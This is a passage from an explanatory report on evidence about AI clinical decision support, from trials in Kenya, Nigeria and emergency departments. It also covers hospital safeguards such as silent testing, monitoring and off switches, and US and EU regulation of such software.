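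Rarer events require even larger trials. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences would take more than 100,000 patients, and Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR it would take about 139,000. The team decided not to extend the trial. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The model cost four US cents per patient, so even a benefit near the middle of that range would be well worth having.

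Alastair Denniston, a co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better by themselves. Correcting the treatment of a cold does little for the patient. The trial's outcome measure may also have missed some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur, which turned out to come from a congenital defect. Without the alert, she would have sent him home. If his cold had then cleared up within two weeks and nobody had found the defect, his treatment would have counted as a success in the trial.

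The two groups were also less separate than the design suggests. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, at mostly the same clinics, so many officers in the control group had probably just used AI Consult for eleven weeks. If they kept what they had learned, the difference between the groups would shrink. Officers at the same clinic could discuss cases, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool.

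In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized. The reviewers attributed none of these deaths or hospitalizations to the software, but there were too few events to rule out a rare but serious harm.

### Better notes and partly followed advice

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult on each of the three. This agrees with the 2025 study, and this time OpenAI did not choose the raters.

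Measures of specific decisions did not improve in the same way. Among feverish patients, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, counting those who rightly received none. Officers with AI Consult were no better at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition, or at avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs. Some of these comparisons involved fewer than 200 patients per group, so they could have missed a moderate improvement. Officers in the AI group did prescribe slightly cheaper antibiotics, and the savings of about 15 cents per patient exceeded the cost of running the model.

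The panel then judged 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 1.1% in the worst category. This is much better than the drug alerts in most hospitals. But Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If a third of them set off a red alert, a 4.2% rate would mean more than 5,000 visits a year with an unsafe or inappropriate alert.

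Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified. By comparison, most overrides of drug interaction alerts at the Harvard-affiliated practices were appropriate. At Penda the advice was usually good but officers often responded to it inadequately, which a more accurate model would not by itself change. However, the panel may not have known when a patient had refused a test or could not pay for a drug.

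### Doctors who saw the same patients in Kano

In both Kenyan studies, the doctors who rated the care had only the officer's notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, found a way to check such ratings. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients between January and May 2025. For each patient, the health worker wrote a plan, received a language model's comments and wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient from scratch and provided the treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. Afterwards the doctor compared the two plans without being told which was which. A software error had fixed the order of the plans in the first weeks, so the team used these ratings only for the 491 patients seen after it was corrected.

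The health workers liked the advice. They changed the prescription for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%. They reported that the model helped them give better care in 95% of cases and made an error in only 0.5%.

The doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans. After the model's advice, that share was about one percentage point lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed drug (by 2.5 points) or needed instructions (2.2 points), but they included more useless tests. The share of very harmful plans may also have fallen by about a point.

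Abaluck and colleagues also tested patients for three common conditions, whether or not anyone had ordered a test. The model's advice led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, of which one was positive. Testing everyone with suitable symptoms found anaemia in about 11%, so the added tests found it less often than testing those patients at random would have. The advice also led health workers to add 15 tests for urinary infection, of which one was positive, and to drop 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. In the remaining malaria case, the model's advice was to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

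For 59 patients, the team also sent the notes to academic doctors in Kano who had not met the patients. These were mostly cases where the plans seemed harmful or the advice had made a large difference, so they are not typical, but both sets of doctors rated the same plans:

| Effect of the model's advice | Academic doctors, from notes | Doctors who saw the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of plans with an error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
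| Change in share of plans risking short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Preference for the revised plan over the original | +25 points | −7 points |

The last row is the share of patients for whom the doctor thought the revised plan was less harmful, minus the share for whom the doctor thought the original was. No figure in the right-hand column is clearly different from zero. With so few patients, chance could just about explain the gap between the two groups of doctors on errors, but it is a less plausible explanation for the gap in their preferences.

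The academic doctors may still have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model often recommended more treatment. The academic doctors had more training and may have given proper weight to the risk of a stroke years later, while the doctors at the clinic may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the pills.

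### Following good and bad advice alike

Health workers in Kano were supposed to adopt only the advice they agreed with. The model advising them made nearly four recommendations per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to classify whether following each recommendation would bring the plan closer to the doctor's. It classified 53% as bringing the plan closer, 35% as moving it further away, and the rest as doing neither.

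The health workers accepted 37% of the model's suggested changes that moved the plan closer to the doctor's and 34% of those that moved it further away, which is hardly better than choosing at random. They did best with general advice to patients and worst with laboratory tests, where most of the changes they accepted moved the plan away from the doctor's. The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard, and the health workers might have been more careful if they had actually been treating the patients. But the result resembles the automation bias found in simulated cases, and it undermines the common assurance that a clinician will catch the model's mistakes.

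Poor notes explain part of the problem, because a model can't prompt questions about a symptom that nobody mentioned unless something in the record suggests it. In Kano, the model's recommendations about tests improved when the team gave it the doctor's description of the patient instead of the health worker's. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's, so better information closed only a small part of the gap.

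### What a graded note can measure

An officer might see a child with a fever and write "malaria, give antimalarial". AI Consult then shows a prompt about a stiff neck, a rash and a test result, and the officer adds "no neck stiffness, no rash, test ordered". A reviewer will rightly give the second note a higher mark, but cannot tell whether the officer went back and examined the child, which would have improved the care, or only typed the words.

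Grading notes is a biased test of a tool that helps to write them, even if the graders are independent and do not know who used it. This problem is worse with language models than with older software, because the model processes the same note that the reviewer will read and flags the same gaps. A drug interaction alert could change a prescription, but it did not make the rest of the record more persuasive.

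Notes are still useful for showing which drugs and tests the officer ordered, and counting those orders gives more reliable evidence than judging whether the history looks thorough. For everything else, researchers need information from outside the clinician's notes, such as a second doctor's examination, as in Kano, or laboratory tests given to every patient. Both are expensive, but examining a few hundred patients twice may reveal more about the quality of diagnosis than reading tens of thousands of notes.

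AI Consult's gains at Penda may still have been real. The Kano health workers gave the model a complete plan and got back long comments, which 44% of the workers found too wordy. They also had no equivalent of Penda's months of redesign and coaching. They said they would have referred 77% of the patients to a doctor, so most of the cases were beyond their usual work. AI Consult may well have improved care more than the Kano system did, but the ratings of notes in Kenya cannot show by how much.

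### Emergency departments and hospital wards

Penda and the Kano clinics treat outpatients, and there is less evidence from hospitals. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large hospital. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. Over four weeks, 1,138 patients went through two parallel units, only one of which had SHAKED. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers recorded no harm. The typical stay was 4.9 hours in both units, so the system did not measurably speed up care.

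Doctors' use of SHAKED gradually fell from 68% of patients at the start to 30% by the end. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each hour of the shift. By that estimate, a doctor who opened it for 70% of patients in the first hour would open it for about 25% six hours later.

Yesil blames tiredness for the decline over the four weeks, but doctors who tire during a shift recover before the next one, so this cannot explain why use was lower in the fourth week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the advice seldom told them anything new and wasn't worth the time it took to read, even if 99% of it was appropriate. The odds of doctors opening SHAKED were about three times as high when the case involved a radiology consultation, so they apparently had a view of where it helped.

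Penda removed the need for clinicians to open anything, while a European university hospital kept staff using a model on request by giving it different work. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes the hospital's assistant, which was built on the Chinese model Qwen3-235B and placed inside the Epic record. Over five months, 1,028 staff held 14,910 conversations with it, and more than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly. They used it mainly to summarise records, find information and draft notes. This suggests that staff found it useful, but the study measured use rather than accuracy or patients' health, and much of this work is not strictly decision support.

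In a trial with hospital doctors, a model saved time but did not improve diagnosis more than ordinary search tools did. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that 82 doctors from seven hospitals worked through difficult rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with either search tools or Prof. Valmed, a certified medical AI system. The share of correct first diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search. Doctors took 94 seconds per case with the AI and 206 with search. Reaching similar accuracy in less than half the time would be a real benefit in a busy clinic, although the article treats the speed as a danger. The cases were not live patients, so the trial cannot show whether doctors would use the saved time well.

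### Newer models and sicker patients

Researchers have mostly tested the models that came after GPT-4o on patients' records rather than in live care. Harrison reports in *AI in the Emergency Department* that in the 2026 *Science* study of emergency cases, OpenAI's o1 gave the correct diagnosis or something close to it at triage in 67% of cases, compared with 50% and 55% for the two doctors. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (November 2026) reported that language-model agents, which work through a case in several steps, correctly diagnosed 86% to 92% of 546 emergency admissions with one of 12 diseases. Both studies call for trials in live care.

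The agents took more than 90 seconds per case. At Penda, advice that slow would have arrived after the officer had moved on. The delay matters much less in a hospital, where a patient may wait hours for test results, if the software works in the background. A specialised system in the same study took about two seconds and was about as accurate as the weakest agent, so such tools may be quick enough even for a fast-paced clinic.

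The rate of unsafe red alerts at Penda is the finding least likely to apply to newer models, because it depends on the model and on the instructions Penda wrote for it. A stronger model would probably give fewer bad alerts, but a hospital would need to check this. The coaching result may be more likely to apply, because in the 2025 study the same model had little effect on how officers dealt with red alerts until Penda changed how it managed the officers.

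The benefit could be larger or smaller in a richer health system. Richard Riley, one of the trial's authors, told the University of Birmingham that researchers still need to test whether the results apply where standards of care are already high. An experienced specialist makes fewer errors for the tool to correct than a clinical officer working alone. But Penda had unusually good audits and training for its setting, so a clinic with weaker supervision might benefit more if it could also provide the coaching.

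Hospital patients are sicker, so both good and bad advice would affect them more. Bad outcomes are also more common among them, which would at least make a trial easier. If 10% of patients had a bad outcome instead of 2%, researchers could detect the same 23% reduction in odds with about 9,500 patients, roughly as many as Agweyu and colleagues enrolled.

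## Safeguards and the failures they would have caught

Checks requiring fairly little effort would probably have caught many of the failures described so far, but different failures usually needed different checks. A trial run on local patients would have exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, but not the drug company money behind Practice Fusion's pain alert. Hospitals therefore need several safeguards, most of which use staff time that could go to patient care.

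### Silent testing on local patients

In silent mode, a system scores patients as they arrive, but staff do not see the output. After some weeks, analysts compare the scores with the patients' outcomes. Unlike a test on old records, a silent run also shows whether the data arrive in time and in a usable form. In the Thai clinics, for example, Google's team would have learned that the eye-screening model rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs, before those rejections cost any patient a day's pay.

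The best argument for local testing is that results differ widely between hospitals. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold needed to catch 60% of septic patients with version 2 of Epic's model ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many of its septic patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

A silent run can still mislead if analysts include the wrong scores. At Michigan, version 1 of the model looked accurate when researchers included every score up to discharge, but not when they included only scores from before treatment. A hospital that did only the first calculation would have confidently switched the model on.

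The length of the test depends on how common the condition is. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points either way, analysts need roughly this many patients with the condition:

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

Michigan's hospital has about 270 patient encounters a day, 4% of them involving sepsis, so it would see that many sepsis cases in nine days. A hospital a tenth of the size would need about three months. A children's emergency department where one visit in 300 involves sepsis would need nearly 28,000 visits, which could take a year or more.

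Delaying the use of a system that works can harm patients. At Penda, AI Consult was running silently when it gave red alerts about a young adult with chest pain who later died. Nobody knows whether the patient would have lived if clinicians had seen the alerts. A silent run should at least have an end date, and someone should review the most alarming outputs during it.

Some systems, such as new ordering systems, cannot run silently because staff have to enter their orders into them. A silent run therefore could not have revealed the delays at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Silent runs also cannot show whether clinicians will ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

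### Thresholds set by staff time

Hospitals often choose an alert threshold based on the share of sick patients they want to catch. They could instead work out how many patients staff can check properly in a day and set the threshold to flag about that many. Figures from Wong and colleagues show how much the workload can differ at the same sensitivity. The last row assumes that checking a patient takes ten minutes.

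| | Michigan | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per day | 272 | 270 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 35 |
| Patients flagged per day | about 50 | about 14 |
| Staff time per day | over 8 hours | over 2 hours |

If Michigan could spare a nurse for only four hours a day, it would have to raise the alert threshold until the model flagged only about 24 patients, and it would then catch fewer than 60% of patients with sepsis. The hospital could then decide whether detecting that share of cases justified the nurse's time.

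The workload also depends on what staff do with an alert. In Wong and colleagues' study, one in every four to eight alerts was followed by sepsis during the hospital stay, but only one in every 24 to 69 was followed by sepsis within four hours. A team that adds flagged patients to a watch list can therefore use a lower alert threshold than one that expects a nurse to go to the bedside immediately every time.

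A count of this kind would have warned the designers of the heart-failure alert in Pittsburgh. Their rules fired over 50 times a day for patients whose main diagnosis was not heart failure. But limiting the number of alerts does not make them more accurate. If a model ranks patients no better than chance, the 24 it flags are no more likely to need attention than 24 chosen at random. Raising the threshold also leaves out some patients who needed attention, and a hospital may find it hard to defend that choice to their families.

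### Staged release with a comparison group

A hospital can switch a system on in some wards before others, ideally in random order, and compare the results. The Saudi sepsis trial and Kaiser Permanente's study of its deterioration alert both used staggered introductions.

A staged release might have revealed the problem at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which moved all its orders onto the computer in six days. If half of the 548 transferred children had remained on paper, and the old and new death rates had held, about 8 children would have died in the paper group and 18 in the computer group, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance. Measuring how long urgent drugs took to reach the bedside would have shown the delays within days, without relying on death counts.

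Someone with the authority to act must monitor the results. The University of Pennsylvania's ethics board stopped the trial of a blocking alert for warfarin because four patients had gone without a drug they needed. If the hospital had installed the alert everywhere without a trial, those delays might have been handled as four separate complaints.

Running two systems side by side creates risks. A child's prescription may go missing when the child moves from a ward with paper orders to one with computer orders. Staff also apply what they learn in one group to the other, as probably happened at Penda, which makes a real benefit look smaller. For cancer treatment, a hospital could wait years for enough deaths or relapses to compare. A blinded panel like the one in Bangkok would have given a buyer of Watson for Oncology a useful answer much sooner.

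### Monitoring for drift and broken rules

A system that works when it goes live can fail later. A rule may break because another program has changed a code, and a risk model may drift, becoming less accurate as patients, treatments and record-keeping change.

The simplest monitor counts how often each alert appears and notifies someone if the number jumps or falls. It would have caught the surge in sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It could easily have missed the broken thyroid alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital, because its count fell gradually over more than three years.

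Suppose an alert appears 100 times a week, and the count falls by 1% each week. The drop from one week to the next is about one alert, much less than the ordinary random variation of about ten. After a year, however, the four-week total will have fallen from about 400 to about 240, so a comparison with the same month of the previous year would show the decline clearly.

Testing with a fictitious patient would have revealed the thyroid fault even sooner. After each software change, a technician orders amiodarone for this patient and checks that the alert appears. The technician has to place a new order each time, because a saved test record would have kept the drug's old code and continued to pass while the rule failed for every new patient. The check takes only a few minutes, but a hospital with hundreds of rules would have to automate it or start with the rules that prevent the worst harm.

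Accuracy is harder to monitor after launch because alerts change what clinicians do. An alert can prompt the orders that make a patient count as septic. It can also lead to antibiotics so early that the patient never meets the criteria, and analysts will then count the alert as false. Wong and colleagues describe this as a widely recognised challenge without a standard solution. A hospital could hide a small random share of its alerts to preserve a comparison, but it would then withhold warnings it believes are useful.

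### A named owner and an off switch

Monitoring achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what it finds. The heart-failure alert in Pittsburgh was poorly designed, but its team withdrew it within eight weeks. MD Anderson, by contrast, kept extending its Watson contract without using the system on patients.

Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that technology leaders at some hospitals now design an AI tool's off switch before the tool goes live.

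A hospital that can switch off a model also needs a fallback for when it does. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study relied on Epic's model for patient care, so they could not mute it long enough to test both versions silently. If a hospital's nurses no longer do their own sepsis checks, switching off a mediocre model may be more dangerous than leaving it on.

The owner also has to find out that something is wrong, which happened only by chance at Brigham and Women's. An owner who responds mainly to complaints may switch off useful systems, because doctors annoyed by an alert will speak up more readily than patients it has helped.

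### Human review of advice

Hospitals usually rely on the treating clinician to catch bad advice. This requires no extra staff, but it is a weak safeguard. In Kano, Nigeria, health workers accepted a language model's unhelpful suggestions almost as often as its helpful ones, and in San Francisco both the doctor and the pharmacist dismissed the overdose warnings.

A separate reviewer with time for the task, like the nurses who screened Kaiser's alerts, seems to do better.

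Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI to screen requests for treatment approval in six states. It concerns payment, not advice to clinicians, but it too suggests that dedicated reviewers can change many of an AI's decisions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore reversed 22 of every 38 decisions not to approve. That doesn't prove the reviewers were right each time, but it shows that they were not simply agreeing with the AI.

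Separate review takes more staff time as the alerts get less accurate. At Michigan's 60% threshold, a reviewer would need a full shift every day to check the flagged patients, about seven in eight of whom would not have sepsis. The reviewer also sees only the patients the system flags, so this safeguard does not help those it misses.

### Extra checks for language models

Hospitals can test a language model silently, release it in stages and make someone responsible for it, as they can with older software. But because suppliers update these models and their answers can vary, three further measures are important.

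The first safeguard is version control. The hospital records exactly which model it is using and what instructions and guidelines the model is given, and does not let any of them change without approval. This only delays changes, because suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. Delay can also harm patients if the new version makes fewer mistakes.

Before each change to the system, the hospital should run a fixed set of local cases several times, including some in which a wrong answer would be dangerous. To save doctors' time, it can run the cases on both the old and new versions and ask doctors to read only the answers that differ in substance.

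If a model makes no serious errors in 300 test cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. At that rate, a hospital that uses the model for 50,000 patients a year would have about 500 serious errors. Testing before release therefore has to be combined with checks on live use.

Those checks depend on a log that records what the model advised, whether the advice appeared on the screen, and what the clinician did next. At Penda, nobody could establish whether the officer treating an infant who later died had seen AI Consult's advice to give oxygen. A complete log would not have saved the child, but it would have shown whether the system failed to display the advice or the officer failed to act on it.

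The hospital can also ask doctors to grade a sample of the logged advice. Penda's panel judged 4.2% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and put 1.1% in the worst category. At those rates, a monthly sample of 100 red alerts would almost always contain at least one that was unsafe or inappropriate, but about a third of these samples would contain none from the worst category. With small audits, the hospital can therefore detect a problem long before it can tell whether the problem is getting worse.

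Logs contain private patient information, and a court may use them as evidence against the hospital. This may discourage some hospitals from keeping logs, but a hospital without them will struggle to show that its software worked properly.

### How many hospitals test and monitor

American hospitals now commonly report testing their predictive models. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which about 65% of hospitals reported using such models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to test, so patients at poorer hospitals may have less protection.

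*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a federal analysis of the next year's survey, found that 71% of hospitals used such models. About four in five of these hospitals said they evaluated accuracy, and a similar share said they monitored models after launch. The surveys do not show how thorough these checks were, because a hospital might answer "yes" whether it had checked one model once or checked all of its models continuously.

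*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch. This is better evidence of a gap in published research than of Yesil's claim that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. A study may not mention oversight that exists, especially if it is about how a team built the model, and 12 studies are too few to represent hospitals in general.

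Both findings can be true, because a hospital may have an analyst who checks a model's accuracy every few months but no regular way for a nurse to report that its warnings come too late.

### What the FDA regulates

In the United States, much decision support does not need the FDA's approval. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some of it from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency now interprets that exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

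- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely primarily on them.

The training provider CITI Program lists drug interaction and allergy alerts among the typical exempt products. Google's eye-screening model reads images, so it would not be exempt. According to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that predicts future heart disease from established data such as blood pressure and smoking can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is a regulated device. By that reasoning, a warning that a patient may develop sepsis in the next few hours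 should be regulated.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance loosened the rules for software that recommends a single option. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will now exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning it will not enforce its device rules, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out. Developers therefore have considerable room to decide that their own products qualify. The day after issuing the guidance, the FDA also withdrew a separate document on how to evaluate medical software clinically, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

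The evidence most clearly undermines the fourth condition. It assumes that professionals who can check the software's advice will do so well enough to make the software safe, but the health workers in Kano did not. The basis a product shows for its advice may also not be the real one. Watson for Oncology showed doctors journal articles, but its recommendations came from the judgement of specialists in New York. A language model's explanation may also have little to do with how it reached its answer.

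FDA approval would not have prevented every failure. The agency approved the first mammography software, which could mark cancers but did not help radiologists find more of them. A review before sale also cannot catch a rule that breaks three years later.

### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

Disclosure gives buyers information without requiring a regulator to approve the product. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health records have had to make 31 facts available about any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis score. Nonalgorithmic lists the main ones, including who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed, its known risks, and plans for monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this set of facts, known as a model card,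 to a food nutrition label.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a final rule in October 2026 that removes both duties, including the model card requirement. The rule generally takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but removed only 14. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back.

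ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination should address the safety of algorithms. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026) presents the whole rule as a way to lower barriers for new developers and give hospitals more choice. The government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, but much of that comes from other changes (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, welcomed several of the adjustments but did not mention model cards.

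Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers had always been the teams that buy software and check its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good answer to ONC's first argument, because those teams need the cards even if few clinicians read them.

A card for the first version of Epic's sepsis model could have shown that Epic identified sepsis from billing data and tested the model at three sites. A hospital that read this should have tested the model on its own patients. The card would not have revealed the label leakage, because Epic's reported accuracy could be correct by Epic's own definition and still be a poor measure of how well the model gave early warning.

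Disclosure also depends on the seller's honesty. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), federal rules had already required developers to name the funding source of older kinds of decision support. But a company paid by a drug maker to influence prescriptions can leave that fact off a form. Independently checking the pain alert against national opioid guidelines would have been a stronger safeguard.

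After 28 December, hospitals that want these facts will have to demand them in their contracts. This shifts some of the work from developers to hospitals. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview* (2026) estimated that the original, broader proposal would save each developer an average of 4,000 hours in the first year. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. If each spent 42 hours obtaining and checking the facts about that one product, together they would spend about 4,000 hours, as much as the average developer was expected to save. Large systems can spare the time and can threaten to buy elsewhere, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers.

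### European law

The European Union regulates more of this software than the United States does. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. The regulation has no broad exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Many products certified under the previous rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

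The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need such an assessment. The system must keep automatic logs, and the people overseeing it must be able to stop it and be aware of automation bias. Hospitals must monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties closely match the measures that would have helped at Penda and in Pittsburgh, but the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan showed that being aware of automation bias does not eliminate it.

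The Act as adopted gave medical device makers until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to August 2028, and in December it proposed simpler rules for medical devices in general.

### Reporting errors

Hospitals that discover a fault can warn others through ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit that has collected reports of problems with medical devices since 1972. In 2026 it extended the scheme to cover AI, including errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue a public warning if they think other hospitals are at risk.

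ECRI points out that no central system tracks how often AI tools in health care produce wrong output or how often that output reaches patients. In its own survey of 124 people, mostly quality and safety managers, 31% had come across an AI output in the previous year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The survey does not show how many AI outputs the respondents' hospitals produced, so it cannot give an error rate.

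The large share who were unsure may be the most useful result, because nobody reports an error they have not recognised. A reporting scheme would work well for a fault like the order form in San Francisco, which kept the wrong units. The same form may be in use at many hospitals, and one clear report could warn them all. The scheme would be much less likely to catch an alert that had stopped appearing, or a case where a doctor followed a plausible but wrong diagnosis and considered it an ordinary mistake.

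### Lighter or stricter rules

One argument for lighter rules is that delaying the software could harm the patients treated without it. About 204 of every 1,000 patients in Kaiser's comparison group died within 30 days. If the alert programme really lowered the risk of death by 16%, delaying it for a year would lead to about 33 avoidable deaths for every 1,000 such patients. Most of these would look like ordinary deaths from serious illness, so nobody would blame a regulator for them.

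Care without the tool can also be poor. At Penda, doctors reviewing the notes found treatment errors in more than half of visits by officers without AI Consult. An American rule that delayed or priced out a similar product would protect patients from its bad advice but leave them with those errors. Covington reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it held back innovation and imposed conditions that the law did not clearly require.

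Supporters of stricter rules can point to cases where sellers decided how much to test, for example IBM, which sold Watson for Oncology without a trial. It is hard for a hospital to make up for a seller's inadequate testing by itself. It sees only its own patients, may lack analysts, and often buys the software as part of a record system that it cannot easily replace. If every hospital has to discover the same weakness separately, many patients will be exposed to it first.

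The disagreement is partly about how well tests before sale predict what happens afterwards, and their record is poor at predicting both success and failure. The mammography software passed the FDA's review but did not help. The simple qSOFA score misses many cases of sepsis, yet deaths fell when Saudi hospitals used it for alerts. A demanding accuracy test might have let through the mammography software and excluded qSOFA.

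This favours rules that let a low-risk product into use fairly quickly but require its developer to keep measuring how it performs and to publish the results. Such rules would cost developers money every year, and software that can delay urgent treatment or choose a dangerous drug would still need a trial. The United States has made entry easier without adding these requirements. From 28 December, no federal rule will require developers to keep checking that their predictive tools work if the FDA does not review those tools.
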